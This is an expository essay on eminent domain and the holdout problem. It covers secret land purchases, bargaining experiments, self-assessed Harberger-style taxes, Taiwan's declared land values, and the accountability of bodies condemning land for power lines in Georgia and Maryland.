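Economists and lawyers who take holdouts seriously often conclude that the public-use requirement focuses on the wrong thing. The best-known version of this argument is by the law professor Thomas Merrill, in *The Economics of Public Use* (1986). As Miceli and Segerson explain, Merrill distinguished between the ends of a taking, meaning what the new holder will do with the land, and the means, meaning whether the buyer needs force to get it. On the means approach, compulsion is for markets in which sellers have monopoly power, whatever the buyer's purpose. The two approaches disagree about some ordinary cases:

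| Project | Is force justified by its ends? | Is force justified by the need for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highway across many properties | Yes | Yes |
| Police station on one ordinary lot | Yes | No: the city can buy another lot |
| Shopping centre on many small lots | No | Yes |
| One house for a private buyer | No | No |

Policing is a public good, which justifies taxing people to pay for it, but Miceli and Segerson argue that this no more entitles a city to force the sale of a lot for a police station than to conscript police officers. Taking land for a shopping centre is more controversial. They think courts that allow it usually point to jobs and tax revenue, as in *Kelo*, when the better economic reason is the difficulty of assembling the land.

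A seller has monopoly power when the buyer has no substitute for the land, and assembly is only the most common cause of this. *Testimony of Thomas W. Merrill* (2005), given to the US Senate after *Kelo*, mentions rangeland in the West where one neighbour surrounds a parcel and refuses to grant access. About half the states let the owner of such a parcel condemn a right of way. Kelly gives the example of a town with only one hill suitable for a telephone mast. The Utah farmer in *Clark v. Nash* similarly needed a ditch across one particular neighbour's land.

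Merrill did not expect his approach to lead to many takings. He thought the use of condemnation would be "self-limiting" because it requires appraisals, court filings and sometimes a trial, and a government that can buy cheaply in the market will do so instead. This is plausible when a city bears the costs itself, but much less so when a company receives land at the city's expense, as General Motors did at Poletown.

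### Secret buyers

Kelly accepts that holdouts are a problem but denies that private developers need eminent domain to solve it, because they can buy in secret. A developer hires several agents who approach owners separately without naming their client, and often without knowing who the client is. An owner who does not know about the project cannot charge extra for being essential to it, and will sell if the price exceeds what the land is worth to her.

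Developers have often done this. Harvard University bought 14 parcels in Boston for $88 million through a development company. Disney assembled its Florida land the same way in the 1960s, sometimes for little more than $100 an acre. It later used dummy companies to buy about 3,000 acres in Virginia in 11 deals. These were large institutions, and Disney was buying in the countryside, but Kelly also cites two developers in West Palm Beach, Florida, who acquired 26 adjoining blocks in the middle of the city. They used 20 brokers to buy more than 300 parcels from 240 owners in nine months.

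Governments can seldom buy this way. A city that plans an airport must consult airlines, neighbours and regulators, so every owner on the site will learn of the plan before the city makes an offer. Secret purchases would also invite corruption, since an official could tip off a friend who owned land on the site. Kelly therefore concludes that public projects need compulsion and private ones generally don't. This is nearly the opposite of Merrill's conclusion about private projects, and it gives the distinction between public and private use an economic basis.

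Like any voluntary sale, a secret purchase also screens out projects that would destroy value, because an owner who values her house at more than the developer can pay will refuse to sell.

Kelly's examples are successes, so they do not show how many assemblies failed because someone noticed the pattern of purchases. He concedes that a buyer is more likely to be detected when seeking occupied homes in a city than when seeking farmland, though he thinks a developer who is found out can usually resell at little loss. A developer may also need rezoning or a public subsidy before committing, and applying for either can reveal the plan. Secrecy was hardly possible at Fort Trumbull, for example, because the project needed the city council's approval.

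Kelly would not let developers use eminent domain even after their plans are discovered. If discovery gave them the power to condemn, they would have no reason to keep their plans secret. The rule makes sense as an incentive, but some good projects will fail because of it.

Secrecy can also deny sellers a share of the assembly gain. The Florida landowners who sold to Disney's agents got none of it, just as if the state had condemned their land at market value, but they could have refused to sell.

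In his testimony, Merrill raised a different objection to relying on the market. Assembling land in built-up areas is so expensive that developers who must buy by agreement tend to build on open land at the edge of a city, far from most poor neighbourhoods. He therefore doubted that Justice Thomas's narrow test would help the poor. His worry about where jobs go is reasonable, but a poor family gains little from a development that replaces its home. In a later book, Miceli took a position between Merrill's and Kelly's. The Cato Institute quotes him as proposing that courts treat the holdout problem as "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for private use of eminent domain.

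### What happens in the laboratory

Nobody can observe what a parcel is worth to its owner outside a laboratory, but experimenters can assign each participant a value and see who is bluffing. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) tested six versions of a game in which a buyer needed the agreement of several sellers. Holding out was common in all six and paid off on average. But when players had several rounds to negotiate, nearly all the deals eventually went through, and players bargained less aggressively when delay was costly.

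These results are stronger evidence that holdouts delay projects than that they stop them. Across a group of similar experiments with several rounds, failure rates ranged from 0% to 41.4% and averaged 8.7%. Even these figures may exaggerate how often real owners hold out, because in most of the experiments sellers earned nothing by keeping their property and could make money only by holding out for a high price.

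Unlike those experiments, *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter 2017) compared voluntary bargaining with condemnation. According to the 2016 working paper, 150 students took part in 135 negotiations, in which a buyer needed two sellers' parcels. Each parcel was worth between 50 and 100 points to its seller, and the pair was worth between 100 and 250 to the buyer, so in about a third of cases the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer. The players had up to five rounds, and each round of delay cost them 5% of their earnings. The experimenters called the parcels "inputs" to keep opinions about eminent domain from influencing the players.

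The students negotiated under one of three sets of rules:

- **Purchase only.** The buyer had to persuade both sellers. The players lost 18.8% of the value available to them.
- **Eminent domain.** The buyer could force a sale at a price of around 50 points, and each side could spend money to move the price in its favour, as litigants do. The players lost 19.4%.
- **Competition.** The buyer could not force a sale but could buy a substitute parcel worth 80% as much to him. The players lost 10.1%.

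Eminent domain nearly eliminated delay but brought no overall gain, because the players spent the savings on fighting over the price. In the working paper, Winn and McCarter calculated that each side should rationally have spent 5 points on this contest, but the average was almost 16. As an example of similar waste in real litigation, they cite Modesto, California, which paid $120,000 for a strip of one resident's land and $180,000 in legal fees.

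Sellers were also not the main cause of delay. When the buyer needed both sellers to agree, 22.6% of sellers turned down an offer worth more than their parcel, while 60% of buyers' final offers were below the theoretically most profitable offer. That benchmark assumes a single round of negotiation, so some of the low offers may have been sensible attempts to start low. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that owners are to blame for every failed sale.

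With a substitute available, only 6.7% of sellers refused a profitable offer, which is not statistically different from the 4.3% under eminent domain. In an earlier experiment by Cadigan's group, the buyer needed any two of three parcels, and none of the 64 attempts failed. These results are good reasons to ask a condemnor whether another site would do. Winn and McCarter give the example of a road through mountains. If there is only one pass, the state may need to force a sale, but a second, slightly worse pass may be enough to bring the owners' prices down.

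The equal losses under the first two sets of rules may not hold generally. Winn and McCarter used only two sellers, and they acknowledge that delay and failure become more common as the number of sellers grows. A highway may cross hundreds of properties. The cost of eminent domain in the experiment also depended heavily on a contest in which spending more money bought a better chance of winning. It might be lower in a court where legal spending had less effect on the outcome.

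### The price of assembly in Los Angeles

Market prices provide evidence from real landowners. Brooks and Lutz (2016), in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, compared the price of Los Angeles land that buyers later combined into larger lots with the price of other land. They reasoned that if assembly were easy, the two prices should be the same, because developers would keep joining lots until there was no extra profit left to pay for a premium. They found that land bought for assembly cost 15% to 40% more, which suggests that something was keeping developers from assembling enough land.

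In the ten-parcel example, premiums of that size would raise the cost of the site from 1,000 to between 1,150 and 1,400. The project would still be profitable, but one with an assembly gain of only 100 would not. According to the American Economic Association, some developers build around an owner who refuses to sell, as when a shopping mall went up on three sides of one woman's house. The association says others abandon the project, which leaves the city more spread out than it should be.

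The premium does not show how much of the holdout problem is strategic, because part of the premium may reflect the subjective value that owners who had not planned to sell placed on their property. The study also measures completed sales, so it cannot show how many of the abandoned projects would have been worthwhile.

### Letting owners decide together

A developer can reduce his own risk by buying options instead of land. Each owner agrees to sell at a fixed price, but only if all the others do too. If nine owners sign at 130, the developer has bought nothing yet, so he can walk away from a tenth who asks for too much. The tenth can still ask for up to 330, which is what remains of the 1,500, but that is far less than the 1,200 she could get from a developer who had already demolished nine houses. The developer can go further by promising everyone the highest price that anyone receives.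 He then cannot give the tenth owner 200 without paying 2,000 for the whole site, so she has good reason to believe him when he refuses. But he must choose a price in advance without knowing how much each owner values her property, and an owner who sincerely wants slightly more will end the project.

Other proposals replace the single owner's veto with a vote. *Land Assembly Districts* (Heller and Hills, 2008) proposes giving a neighbourhood a condominium-like structure, in which the owners decide collectively whether to sell and share the proceeds. If a developer offered the ten owners 1,300, to be divided equally, a majority could accept 130 each and one holdout could no longer stop the sale. The owners would also receive 300 of the assembly gain. They could also refuse the offer, which would have given the residents of Poletown a real say.

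A vote still compels the losing side, and a majority can approve a harmful sale or reject a beneficial one. If nine owners value their parcels at 100 and the tenth values hers at 700, they will vote nine to one for a sale that destroys 100 of value. If six owners value their parcels at 140 and the other four at 50, six of the ten will reject an offer of 130 each, even though the land is worth only 1,040 to all ten together. *Direct Voting by Property Owners* recommends such votes where the stakes are high and similar for all owners and there are few effects on outsiders. A street of similar houses might qualify, though tenants would lose their homes without a vote.

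Requiring a supermajority instead of a simple majority protects dissenters better but gives holdouts back some of their power. The Mercatus Center favours high supermajorities, both to form a neighbourhood bargaining association and to accept an offer. Chinese cities have tried something similar in urban redevelopment, which Chen describes in *Invited Takings*. Owners vote twice on whether to sell to the government, and each vote requires a supermajority. The government can then condemn the property of those who voted no. Chen reports that this overcame holdouts without much use of eminent domain, though the threat of it may have persuaded some owners to agree.

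Land readjustment lets owners keep a place in the neighbourhood. They pool their land, an agency lays out new streets and plots, and each owner gets back a smaller plot that is worth more because of the improvements. An owner who puts in 1,000 square metres worth $100 each might get back 650 worth $200 each, ending up with $130,000 of land instead of $100,000. The agency uses the remaining land for roads and parks and can sell some of it to cover its costs.

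According to the Cato Institute's *Reassembling Fragmented Land*, Frankfurt adopted the method around the start of the twentieth century under a law called the Lex Adickes, and Japan, Korea and Taiwan used it on a much larger scale to redevelop their cities after the Second World War. Western Australia and the Indian state of Gujarat have used it too. It works best where the new plan still has room for many owners, as when irregular fields become a suburb with proper streets. It would have been little use at Poletown, where one factory needed the whole site, leaving no plots to return to the owners.

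These methods don't solve the problem of the owner who sincerely wants to stay. Options let her stop the project, while voting and land pooling may override her without measuring her loss. A tax on the price each owner declares is meant to encourage honesty, because a holdout who declares a high price owes more tax.

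## Self-assessed prices and forced sale to whoever values property more

Under a self-assessed tax, an owner declares a price for her property, pays a percentage of it in tax every year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Suppose the tax is 2.5% and the owner would not willingly sell her house for less than $260,000. If she declares that price, she pays $6,500 a year. Declaring $400,000 would make a forced sale less likely but cost her $10,000 a year. Declaring $150,000 would cost only $3,750 a year, but somebody could buy the house for $110,000 less than it is worth to her. The tax discourages her from declaring too high a price, and the risk of a forced sale discourages her from declaring too low a price, so in theory no court or appraiser has to guess what the house is worth to her.

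### From Sun Yat-sen to *Radical Markets*

Governments used declared prices long before economists studied them. Denmark charged ships a toll on the declared value of their cargo, and the Crown could buy the cargo at that value. Early in the twentieth century, the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen proposed a similar system for land, in which only the government could buy.

According to the law professor Fennell in *Property Attachments* (2019), the American economist Arnold Harberger proposed in 1962 that any willing buyer should be able to force a sale at the owner's self-assessed price. Harberger wanted a property tax for developing countries with weak institutions, and economists often call the result a Harberger tax. The law professor Saul Levmore developed the idea in 1982, but he also saw it mainly as a way to raise revenue.

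In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner and Weyl (2017) gave the self-assessed tax a much larger purpose. They argue that private ownership itself keeps property from the people who would use it best, and their tax would cover nearly everything people own. They imagine a stranger who likes a parked car, pays the listed price on his phone and drives it away. If an owner left something off the register, anyone could take it for free. Their book *Radical Markets* (2018) renamed the tax the "common ownership self-assessed tax", or COST.

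Miceli and Segerson thought a true holdout problem arises only when a buyer needs several parcels. Posner and Weyl think any sale can fail for a similar reason, because an owner who doesn't know what a buyer would pay will usually ask for more than the lowest price she would accept. They rely on a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. It shows that if the seller can refuse and the two sides aren't both certain that the buyer values the property more, no method of bargaining guarantees a sale in every case where the buyer does value it more. A review from the Cato Institute calls Posner and Weyl's comparison of ownership with monopoly highly exaggerated, since most homes, cars and shares have close substitutes. Substitutes limit an owner's markup but seldom eliminate it.

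### The price an owner will name

Suppose a property is worth v to its owner, who declares a price p. One potential buyer appears during the year. The probability that he values the property at less than p is F(p), so he buys it with probability 1 − F(p). If the tax rate is t, the owner's expected payoff is:

(1 − F(p))p + F(p)v − tp

The three terms are the price if she sells, the property's value if she keeps it, and the tax. Her best price satisfies:

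(p − v)f(p) = 1 − F(p) − t

Here f(p) is the probability density of the buyer's value at p, which measures how likely a small increase in the price is to lose the sale. At the best price, the profit she risks losing by asking for a dollar more (the left side) equals what she gains (the right side), which is an extra dollar if the sale goes through, minus the extra tax.

She names her true value when t equals 1 − F(v), the chance that a buyer values the property more than she does. Suppose that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and that hers is 60. The formula then gives p = 80 − 50t:

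| Tax rate | Declared price | Chance of a sale | Average loss from missed or wasteful sales | Owner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20% | 2 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 30% | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 40% | 0 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50% | 0.5 | 25 |

The owner in this example values the property at 60. Without the tax, a buyer who values it at 75 does not get it, although a sale would create 15 of value. At a tax rate of 0.4, every worthwhile sale happens. At 0.6, the owner declares less than 60 to save tax, so a buyer who values the property at 55 can take it and destroy 5 of value.

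The last column shows who pays for the improvement. Raising the rate from 0 to 0.4 creates 2 of value on average but costs the owner 28. The treasury receives 24 and the buyer gains 6, so nearly all of the owner's loss is a transfer to other people. Whether the tax is fair depends largely on what the government does with the money.

### Why not tax at the turnover rate?

Posner and Weyl define the turnover rate as the chance that a buyer who values the property more than its owner appears in a given year. A tax at that rate leads owners to declare their true values, but it also discourages them from improving their property. In one example, an owner can spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value from $100,000 to $200,000, both to her and to any buyer. If the tax is 30%, declaring the higher value costs her another $30,000. She keeps only $70,000 of the gain, so she does not invest. At 10% she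 keeps $90,000, so she does.

The lower rate lets her ask for more than her true value, but in the table, going halfway from no tax to the honest rate still removes three-quarters of the loss. This is because her mark-up shrinks as the tax rises, and the first buyers it stops blocking are those who value the property most. Posner and Weyl calculate that a 10% tax would achieve five-ninths of the improvement in allocation that a 30% tax would, with one-ninth of the harm to investment.

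Weyl and Zhang (2022), in *Depreciating Licenses*, apply the same reasoning to licences for public resources. An owner who pays no tax invests until the last improvement is barely worth its cost, so little is lost if a small tax deters it. But the buyer she only just turns away values the property much more than she does, so there is a large gain if a small cut in her price lets that buyer purchase it. Weyl and Zhang therefore conclude that the best tax rate is always above zero and below the level at which a licence becomes a short-term rental.

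On this basis, and leaving aside the benefits of the revenue, Posner and Weyl suggest a tax of about 2.5% a year on houses, factories and natural resources, well below the turnover rate. They estimate that this would transfer about a third of the value of using the property to the public. They then argue for a higher rate of about 7%, close to the turnover rate for business assets, because the government could use the revenue to cut more harmful taxes, fund public goods or pay everyone a basic income. A tax at that rate would collect around 60% of all income from capital. They acknowledge that only empirical evidence can show how well the system would work.

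### Forced sale without a public purpose

The owner sets the price under a self-assessed tax, whereas a court or jury sets it in a contested condemnation. Posner and Weyl argue that the owner would almost certainly receive more than under eminent domain, since her price can include her attachment to the house. Counting that attachment would correct the error that makes a wasteful taking look profitable at market prices. The tax would also give the public a share of the property's value every year, without relying on a developer's forecast of jobs.

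Under self-assessment, a private buyer could force a sale without a public purpose, a statute or a plan. The one-to-one transfer that Justice Stevens considered suspicious in *Kelo* would become an ordinary purchase. Posner and Weyl think people should not care whether the government or a private buyer takes their property. Garnett's argument about takings for private parties suggests that many would care, even if the price was generous.

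Without a public-purpose requirement, nobody has to ask whether the public gains from a forced sale, and the only evidence that the new use is better is that somebody will pay more for the property. That is often good evidence, but a supermarket might pay a high price for the only competing shop in town in order to close it, and a rich family might outbid a poor one for a house that matters more to the poor family.

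The tax is most attractive for land assembly. In Posner and Weyl's version, a developer could draw a shape on an electronic map, see the total price of the parcels inside it, and compare several sites without alerting anyone. Overcoming Bias' *Between Property and Liability* concludes that eminent domain would no longer be needed.

This depends on secrecy, because Posner and Weyl would generally let owners change their prices at any time. Suppose an owner with a parcel worth 100 hears of a project and raises her price to 400 for three months. At 2.5% a year, she would pay less than 2 in extra tax and might gain 300. A rule against sudden increases would help, but it would also keep owners whose circumstances had changed from promptly raising their prices.

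### Taiwan's declared land values

A 1954 Taiwanese statute, inspired by Sun's ideas, taxed urban land at the value its owner declared and let the government, but no one else, buy it at that value. Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964) reports that officials began enforcing the law in 60 areas in 1956, but that "technical difficulties" prevented them from buying any land at declared prices. Owners therefore risked little by declaring a low value.

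The legislature revised the statute in 1964. If an owner declared a value at least 20% below the official assessment, the government could buy the land at the declared price or tax it at the assessed value. Owners of 97% of the urban land covered made declarations within the first month. In 64.44% of cases they declared exactly 80% of the assessment, and in 34.55% they repeated the assessment. Another 0.87% of declarations were above the assessment, and 0.14% were below 80% of it. Officials gave the owners in this last group another 15 days to reconsider.

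*Taiwan Review* called these results satisfactory, and in terms of compliance they were. But they are almost no evidence of what the land was worth to its owners, most of whom had chosen the lowest figure that would not cause trouble.

Owners have an incentive to understate their prices when the government condemns land for a road, because it may choose the route with little regard to any one owner's declared price. Suppose the chance of condemnation is 0.1% a year and the annual tax is 1.5% of the declared price. Declaring an extra dollar brings the owner a tenth of a cent in expected compensation and costs her 1.5 cents in tax. She should therefore declare as little as the law allows, however much she values the property.

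Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, used data from Taiwan's system between 1954 and 1977 and found that most landowners declared less than market value, mainly because the probability of condemnation was much lower than the tax rate. Owners who lost their land could receive less than under the American rule that self-assessment was supposed to improve. In a later book, reviewed on The Volokh Conspiracy, Chang preferred fair market value, with bonuses for property such as long-occupied homes.

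Taiwan did not test Harberger's version, in which anyone can buy a property at its declared price. Fennell agrees that this gives owners a stronger reason to declare accurately. The same difficulty could still arise for an unusual house that few strangers want, if its owner pays the tax rate set for houses that sell quickly.

### Attachment and ability to pay

A self-assessed tax charges people more for property they are attached to. Suppose two neighbours own identical houses with a market price of $200,000, and one would sell at that price while the other would want $260,000. The second has to declare $60,000 more to avoid being forced to sell for less than she would accept. At a tax rate of 2.5%, she pays an extra $1,500 a year, though her house earns her no more money. The economist Tyler Cowen observed in *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (Marginal Revolution, 2017)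 that the tax forces people to make decisions about their property based on what they can pay for it, when they are used to deciding based on what they would accept for it. Someone might refuse $260,000 for her home and still be unable to afford a tax on that amount.

A single rate also hurts the most attached owners most. In the earlier example, a tax of 0.2 leads an owner who values her property at 60 to declare 70. An owner who values hers at 90 has only a 10% chance of meeting a buyer who values it more, so the same tax leads her to declare 85. If a buyer takes the property, the first owner gains 10 and the second loses 5. Posner and Weyl acknowledge in a footnote that no single rate works perfectly when owners' values are unknown. They would charge lower rates on heirlooms and other things that people rarely sell, but this does not help an attached owner whose house is in the same tax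 category as everyone else's.

Posner and Weyl doubt that strong attachments to property are common and expect them to weaken as people get used to renting and sharing. They even argue that forming fewer attachments is efficient. That may be true of cars, but if homes matter to people as Radin described, a law that discourages attachment to them causes a loss.

They have a better reply to the worry about poor owners, which is that a tax of 5% to 10% would lower the price of private assets by 50% to 75%, because buyers would account for future taxes. Some families who now rent could then afford to buy. If a house's price fell by two-thirds, a 10% tax would cost a little over 3% of the old price each year, compared with about 6% for a typical American owner's mortgage and property taxes.

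This comparison is less favorable for a retired couple who have paid off their mortgage than for a new buyer, because the couple would lose much of their savings and face a larger tax bill. Posner and Weyl suggest using the revenue to compensate such people, phasing in the tax, and letting insurers pay it in return for a share of any profit from a sale. They concede that the insurance works only for owners who accept some chance of having to sell.

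### Hostile buyers, interrupted plans and neighbours

A rich man could use the system to torment a poorer enemy by buying her grandmother's ring. Posner and Weyl reply that the tax on jewellery would be so low that she could protect the ring with a high price, and that if he paid that price she should feel fully compensated. This reply is reasonable if she can afford to declare the ring's full value to her, but it fails if she has named a lower price to save tax or if no amount of money would replace the ring.

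Owners might also struggle to price everything they own. Posner and Weyl point out that people already make similar estimates when they buy insurance, and that software could suggest prices. They would let owners list items together if the items are worth more as a set. Three panels of a painting might be worth $1 million each but $10 million together, so the owner could offer only the whole painting.

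Fennell objects that an owner cannot group years together in the same way. She imagines Alice, who buys a house for her family and wants to stay until her five-year-old finishes school. The house is worth much more to her if she can stay for the whole period. She might declare that higher value and pay tax on it for six years, then lose the house to a buyer halfway through the period. Posner and Weyl's article proposes letting owners delay handing over property for perhaps a year or two, which would give Alice time to move but would not let her stay until her child finishes school. She would have less security than an ordinary tenant has during a lease.

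Declared prices also fail to cover the loss of neighbours. In another of Fennell's examples, five friends live on the same street. One values his house at $400,000 if the others stay but only $100,000 if they leave. A developer buys the other four houses at their declared prices. The remaining owner loses $300,000 and receives nothing, although he has paid tax for years on the higher value. Because the developer does not have to pay for this loss, it can still make wasteful purchases.

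This problem is more serious than a mistake about price, because no price he declared could have been right in both situations. Existing law deals with such effects partly through zoning. Fennell notes that a community could also use zoning to defeat the tax, by refusing permission for whatever a buyer wants to build. Neighbours could then still veto a new use of the property, even though Posner and Weyl's tax would have weakened the owner's veto.

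### Narrower versions

Self-assessment is easier to defend for things that people do not live in. Posner and Weyl describe a dispute over the web address delta.com, which a small internet company registered in 1993. Delta Airlines wanted it, but the two could not agree on a price. The address went to a finance company before the airline got it, and the process took four years. With a declared price, the airline could have bought the address immediately, and it is hard to see who would have suffered.

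Self-assessed prices could also apply to radio licences. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, argue that three-year licences are too short for companies to recover some investments in their networks, while long renewable ones delay the move to better uses. A licence with a declared price and an annual fee would fall between the two. The government could apply it only to new licences, so nobody would lose property they had already paid for.

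Software designers have adapted the mechanism too. *Unihedge* (2021) uses it in a proposed prediction market, where people trade on the future value of an asset. *SACRÉ BLEU* (2024) proposes it for royalties on digital tokens, but the forced-sale offer eventually expires, leaving the owner secure. Neither paper reports a trial with homes or land.

Fennell has proposed schemes that use self-declared prices but limit who can use them and when. In her 2005 scheme, which Posner and Weyl summarise, a factory that wants to pollute a neighbouring laundry must pay for the expected harm and name a price at which the laundry can buy back its right to clean air. Only these two parties can trade. Posner and Weyl object that such schemes still rely on courts to set some of the prices and require the law to identify the buyer in advance.

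For the street of friends, Fennell suggests letting the last owner force the developer to buy his house too. Alternatively, the law could define a block of houses that a buyer must buy whole or not at all. Either rule would make the developer pay for more of the harm she causes. But somebody would have to decide which houses belong to the block, and they couldn't determine that from the owners' declared prices.

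## Who may decide: the accountability of the condemning authority

A self-assessed tax would let any buyer with enough money decide who gets a property. Eminent domain leaves that decision to a legislature, a council, an agency or a company to which one of them has delegated the power. These decision-makers seldom lose anything if they are wrong, because they don't live on the land, they usually pay for it with other people's money, and the market price leaves out part of what the owner loses. Some critics therefore argue that a forced transfer is legitimate only if those who order it are accountable to the people it harms.

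The argument is that an owner who refuses an offer has weighed the price against what the land is worth to her, and condemnation replaces her judgment with an official's. The official has little reason to count her loss carefully unless he could suffer for ignoring it, perhaps by losing an election or a lawsuit.

An elected council answers to all its voters, however, and most of them may gain from the taking. Nine owners cannot outvote a city of 24,000 people. Accountability to the public therefore has to come with some protection for the owner, which suggests four conditions:

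1. An elected body authorises the taking, so voters know whom to remove if they dislike it.
2. The owner gets a hearing before the decision is final. She may know of a cheaper route, or of a loss that no appraisal includes.
3. A court can review the decision. This protects an owner who has lost the vote, as long as the judge can do more than check the paperwork.
4. The recipient keeps a duty to serve the public, so the public does not lose its hold on the land when title passes.

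A taking can meet some of these conditions and still be an abuse. An elected council took the Bruces' resort at Manhattan Beach. The residents of Poletown argued their case before Michigan's highest court, but General Motors was not required to provide any particular number of jobs in Detroit. The fourth condition resembles the test of continuing accountability in *Hathcock*, which Michigan treats as one of three alternative grounds for a transfer. Requiring all four conditions would be much stricter and would rule out clearing a dangerous slum and selling the land to ordinary buyers, which even *Hathcock* allows.

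### Private bodies that condemn land

New London's voters could blame their elected council for approving the Fort Trumbull plan, but the development corporation negotiated with the owners and started proceedings against those who refused to sell. In her Supreme Court dissent in *Kelo*, Justice O'Connor pointed out that voters did not elect the corporation and that its directors and employees were privately appointed.

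O'Connor also mentioned that the plan kept the Italian Dramatic Club, a private cultural organisation, on the parcel reserved for research offices, while three of the owners on the same parcel were to lose their homes. There may have been a good reason for this, but the corporation's directors, unlike elected officials, did not have to defend the choice at the next election.

The owners got a hearing of sorts, since the corporation held neighbourhood meetings while planning the project and the trial lasted seven days. Judicial review was weak because the Supreme Court asked only whether the plan was rational and free of pretext. The project completely failed the fourth condition because the future tenants would have had no duty to serve anyone.

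Private bodies should sometimes be allowed to condemn land. Railways, pipeline companies and electric utilities are also private and unelected, and they have used the power for much longer than development corporations have. They differ from development corporations in how the power is controlled. A legislature grants it by statute for a particular kind of project, a regulator often has to approve the line, and the company typically has to serve customers on regulated terms.

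These safeguards can be weaker in practice. In a Third Circuit case about a gas pipeline, Judge Roth wrote that Congress may give eminent domain to private companies acting in the public interest, but that the Natural Gas Act gives them only the standard power, without the "quick take" that lets some condemnors have the land immediately. The trial judge had nevertheless granted the company a preliminary injunction that effectively gave it immediate possession. An owner can then lose the use of her land before its value is settled, even though Congress never voted to allow this.

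A company with a federal certificate can even condemn a state's land. Jackson Kelly's *Fourth Circuit Vacates But Does Not Reverse District Court Decision* describes an attempt by Columbia Gas to run a short line under a bike trail that Maryland owned beside the Potomac. A federal trial court blocked it. Then, in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that pipeline projects with federal certificates can condemn state-owned land. Maryland's elected government could no longer refuse simply because it owned the trail. Defenders of the ruling can reply that Congress is also elected, and that a pipeline across several states would be hard to build if each could veto it.

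### Georgia's line and the homes in its way

The hardest current cases involve power lines for data centres, whose demand for electricity has grown quickly with artificial intelligence. The utility Georgia Power plans a 35-mile line southwest of Atlanta that would cross more than 300 parcels. *‘My childhood home is being taken’* (Hong, 2026) reports that nearly 30 residential properties are in its path and that construction could begin as early as 2027.

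The company argues that demand has outgrown its existing lines. CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* (2026) reports that the company estimates 70–80% of the new line's power will help serve data centres, with the rest meeting growth in demand from homes and other businesses. A company representative could not confirm that figure to Hong, and a spokesperson said the utility is "not in the data center business".

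The line probably meets the fourth condition, because a utility's duty to serve the public includes serving large customers. Similarly, a road is still open to the public even if one factory's lorries make up three-quarters of its traffic. But the owners are troubled that a family whose house stands on the route cannot choose where the line goes, even though a data centre's developer can often choose where to build.

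Authorisation is less satisfactory. In 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission approved a ten-year plan that included more than 1,000 miles of transmission lines. Georgia's voters elect the commissioners and replaced two that November, so the commission is more directly accountable than most regulators. Still, electing commissioners is a poor substitute for deciding where a line should run, because a voter who wanted reliable power but also wanted the line to miss her neighbour's house could not express both preferences with her vote.

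### The Maryland surveys

The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project would run about 67 miles through Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. More than 400 Maryland properties are in its path (The Daily Record, 2026). The developer is PSEG, a private company based in New Jersey. PJM, which operates the grid for Maryland and 12 other states under federal oversight, chose PSEG's proposal after inviting solutions in February 2023.

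So far the courts have ruled only on surveys. The federal appeals court described the dispute in *PSEG Renewable Transmission LLC v. Arentz Family, LP* (August 2026). A developer in PSEG's position cannot condemn land for a power line in Maryland until the state's Public Service Commission certifies the project. PSEG applied for a certificate in December 2024. A state agency that reviews such applications said it needed field studies of the route, but many owners would not let surveyors in. Maryland law allows surveyors to enter private land for a body "having the power of eminent domain". The owners read the law as giving PSEG that power only once it had the certificate, which would have left it unable to do the surveys it needed to get certified.

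In June 2025, a federal judge ordered the owners to allow access, and the appeals court upheld the order. The appeals court reasoned that Maryland's legislature could not have intended to require a certificate that an applicant had no way to get. It concluded that PSEG had probably acquired the power of eminent domain, for surveys only, when the state agency told it to do the studies. A separate opinion reached the same result on the ground that the legislature had already delegated the power by statute, and that the certificate only determines when a company may use it to take land.

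The separate opinion fits the first condition better, because it traces the power to a law that elected legislators passed. On the majority's account, a private company gained part of a sovereign power because an agency found its application incomplete. Inverse Condemnation's commentary *CA4 Puts the Cart Before the Horse* (2026) calls this a shortcut through the owners' rights. It argues that PSEG should have tried to change the statute, persuaded state officials to act differently, or sued them.

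The owners' lawyer makes a similar point in WCBM's *Baltimore County landowner's family legacy caught in power line court fight* (2026). He says PSEG could have asked a state agency to do the surveys or asked the legislature to clarify the law. The appeals court's answer to the first suggestion was that only an "electric company" can make that request, and PSEG is not one because it doesn't deliver power to retail customers in Maryland and may never do so. The second suggestion is harder to dismiss. Going to the legislature might have taken a long time, but it would have put the question to Marylanders' elected representatives.

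PSEG's lack of retail customers also matters for the fourth condition. If the line enters service, federal regulators will oversee the company as a public utility. But it will owe its duties mainly to a regional grid, and a farmer in Carroll County will have no more claim on it than anyone else the grid serves.

### Reliability against consent

The argument for the Maryland line is stronger than one based on forecasts of jobs or tax revenue. PJM found that rising demand in Maryland and Virginia threatened to overload the grid by 2027, while power stations in the region were closing. According to The Daily Record, PSEG warned of blackouts and possible system collapse. If that is right, the owners and their neighbours would be among those who lose power. Compulsion is also much easier to justify for a power line than for an office park because a line needs a continuous route.

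The need for reliable electricity is also why the power to refuse a power line cannot simply go to the most local elected body. Each county might agree that the region needs a line but prefer that it run through another county. The Carroll County commissioners, who supported the landowners in the appeals court, were representing the people who elected them and had less reason to consider a hospital in Virginia that needs the electricity.

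The owners have two good replies, the first of which concerns who benefits. Joanne Frederick, interviewed by WCBM, bought back her great-grandparents' 100-acre farm in 2020. She links the transmission line to data centres in Northern Virginia and asks what people are willing to give up for them. PSEG accepts that data centres contribute to rising demand but says that electricity on a regional grid crosses state borders.

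The second reply is that the judges relied on cases in which pipeline companies won access or early possession after a federal agency had certified their projects as serving the public. No regulator had yet made such a finding for the Maryland line. The appeals court answered that the evidence did not undermine PJM's view that the line was needed, and that arguments about need belonged in the decision on whether to build it. That answer is reasonable for a survey, but it would be a poor reason to let the company take the land, because nobody in Maryland elects PJM and the owners have not yet had their hearing on the project.

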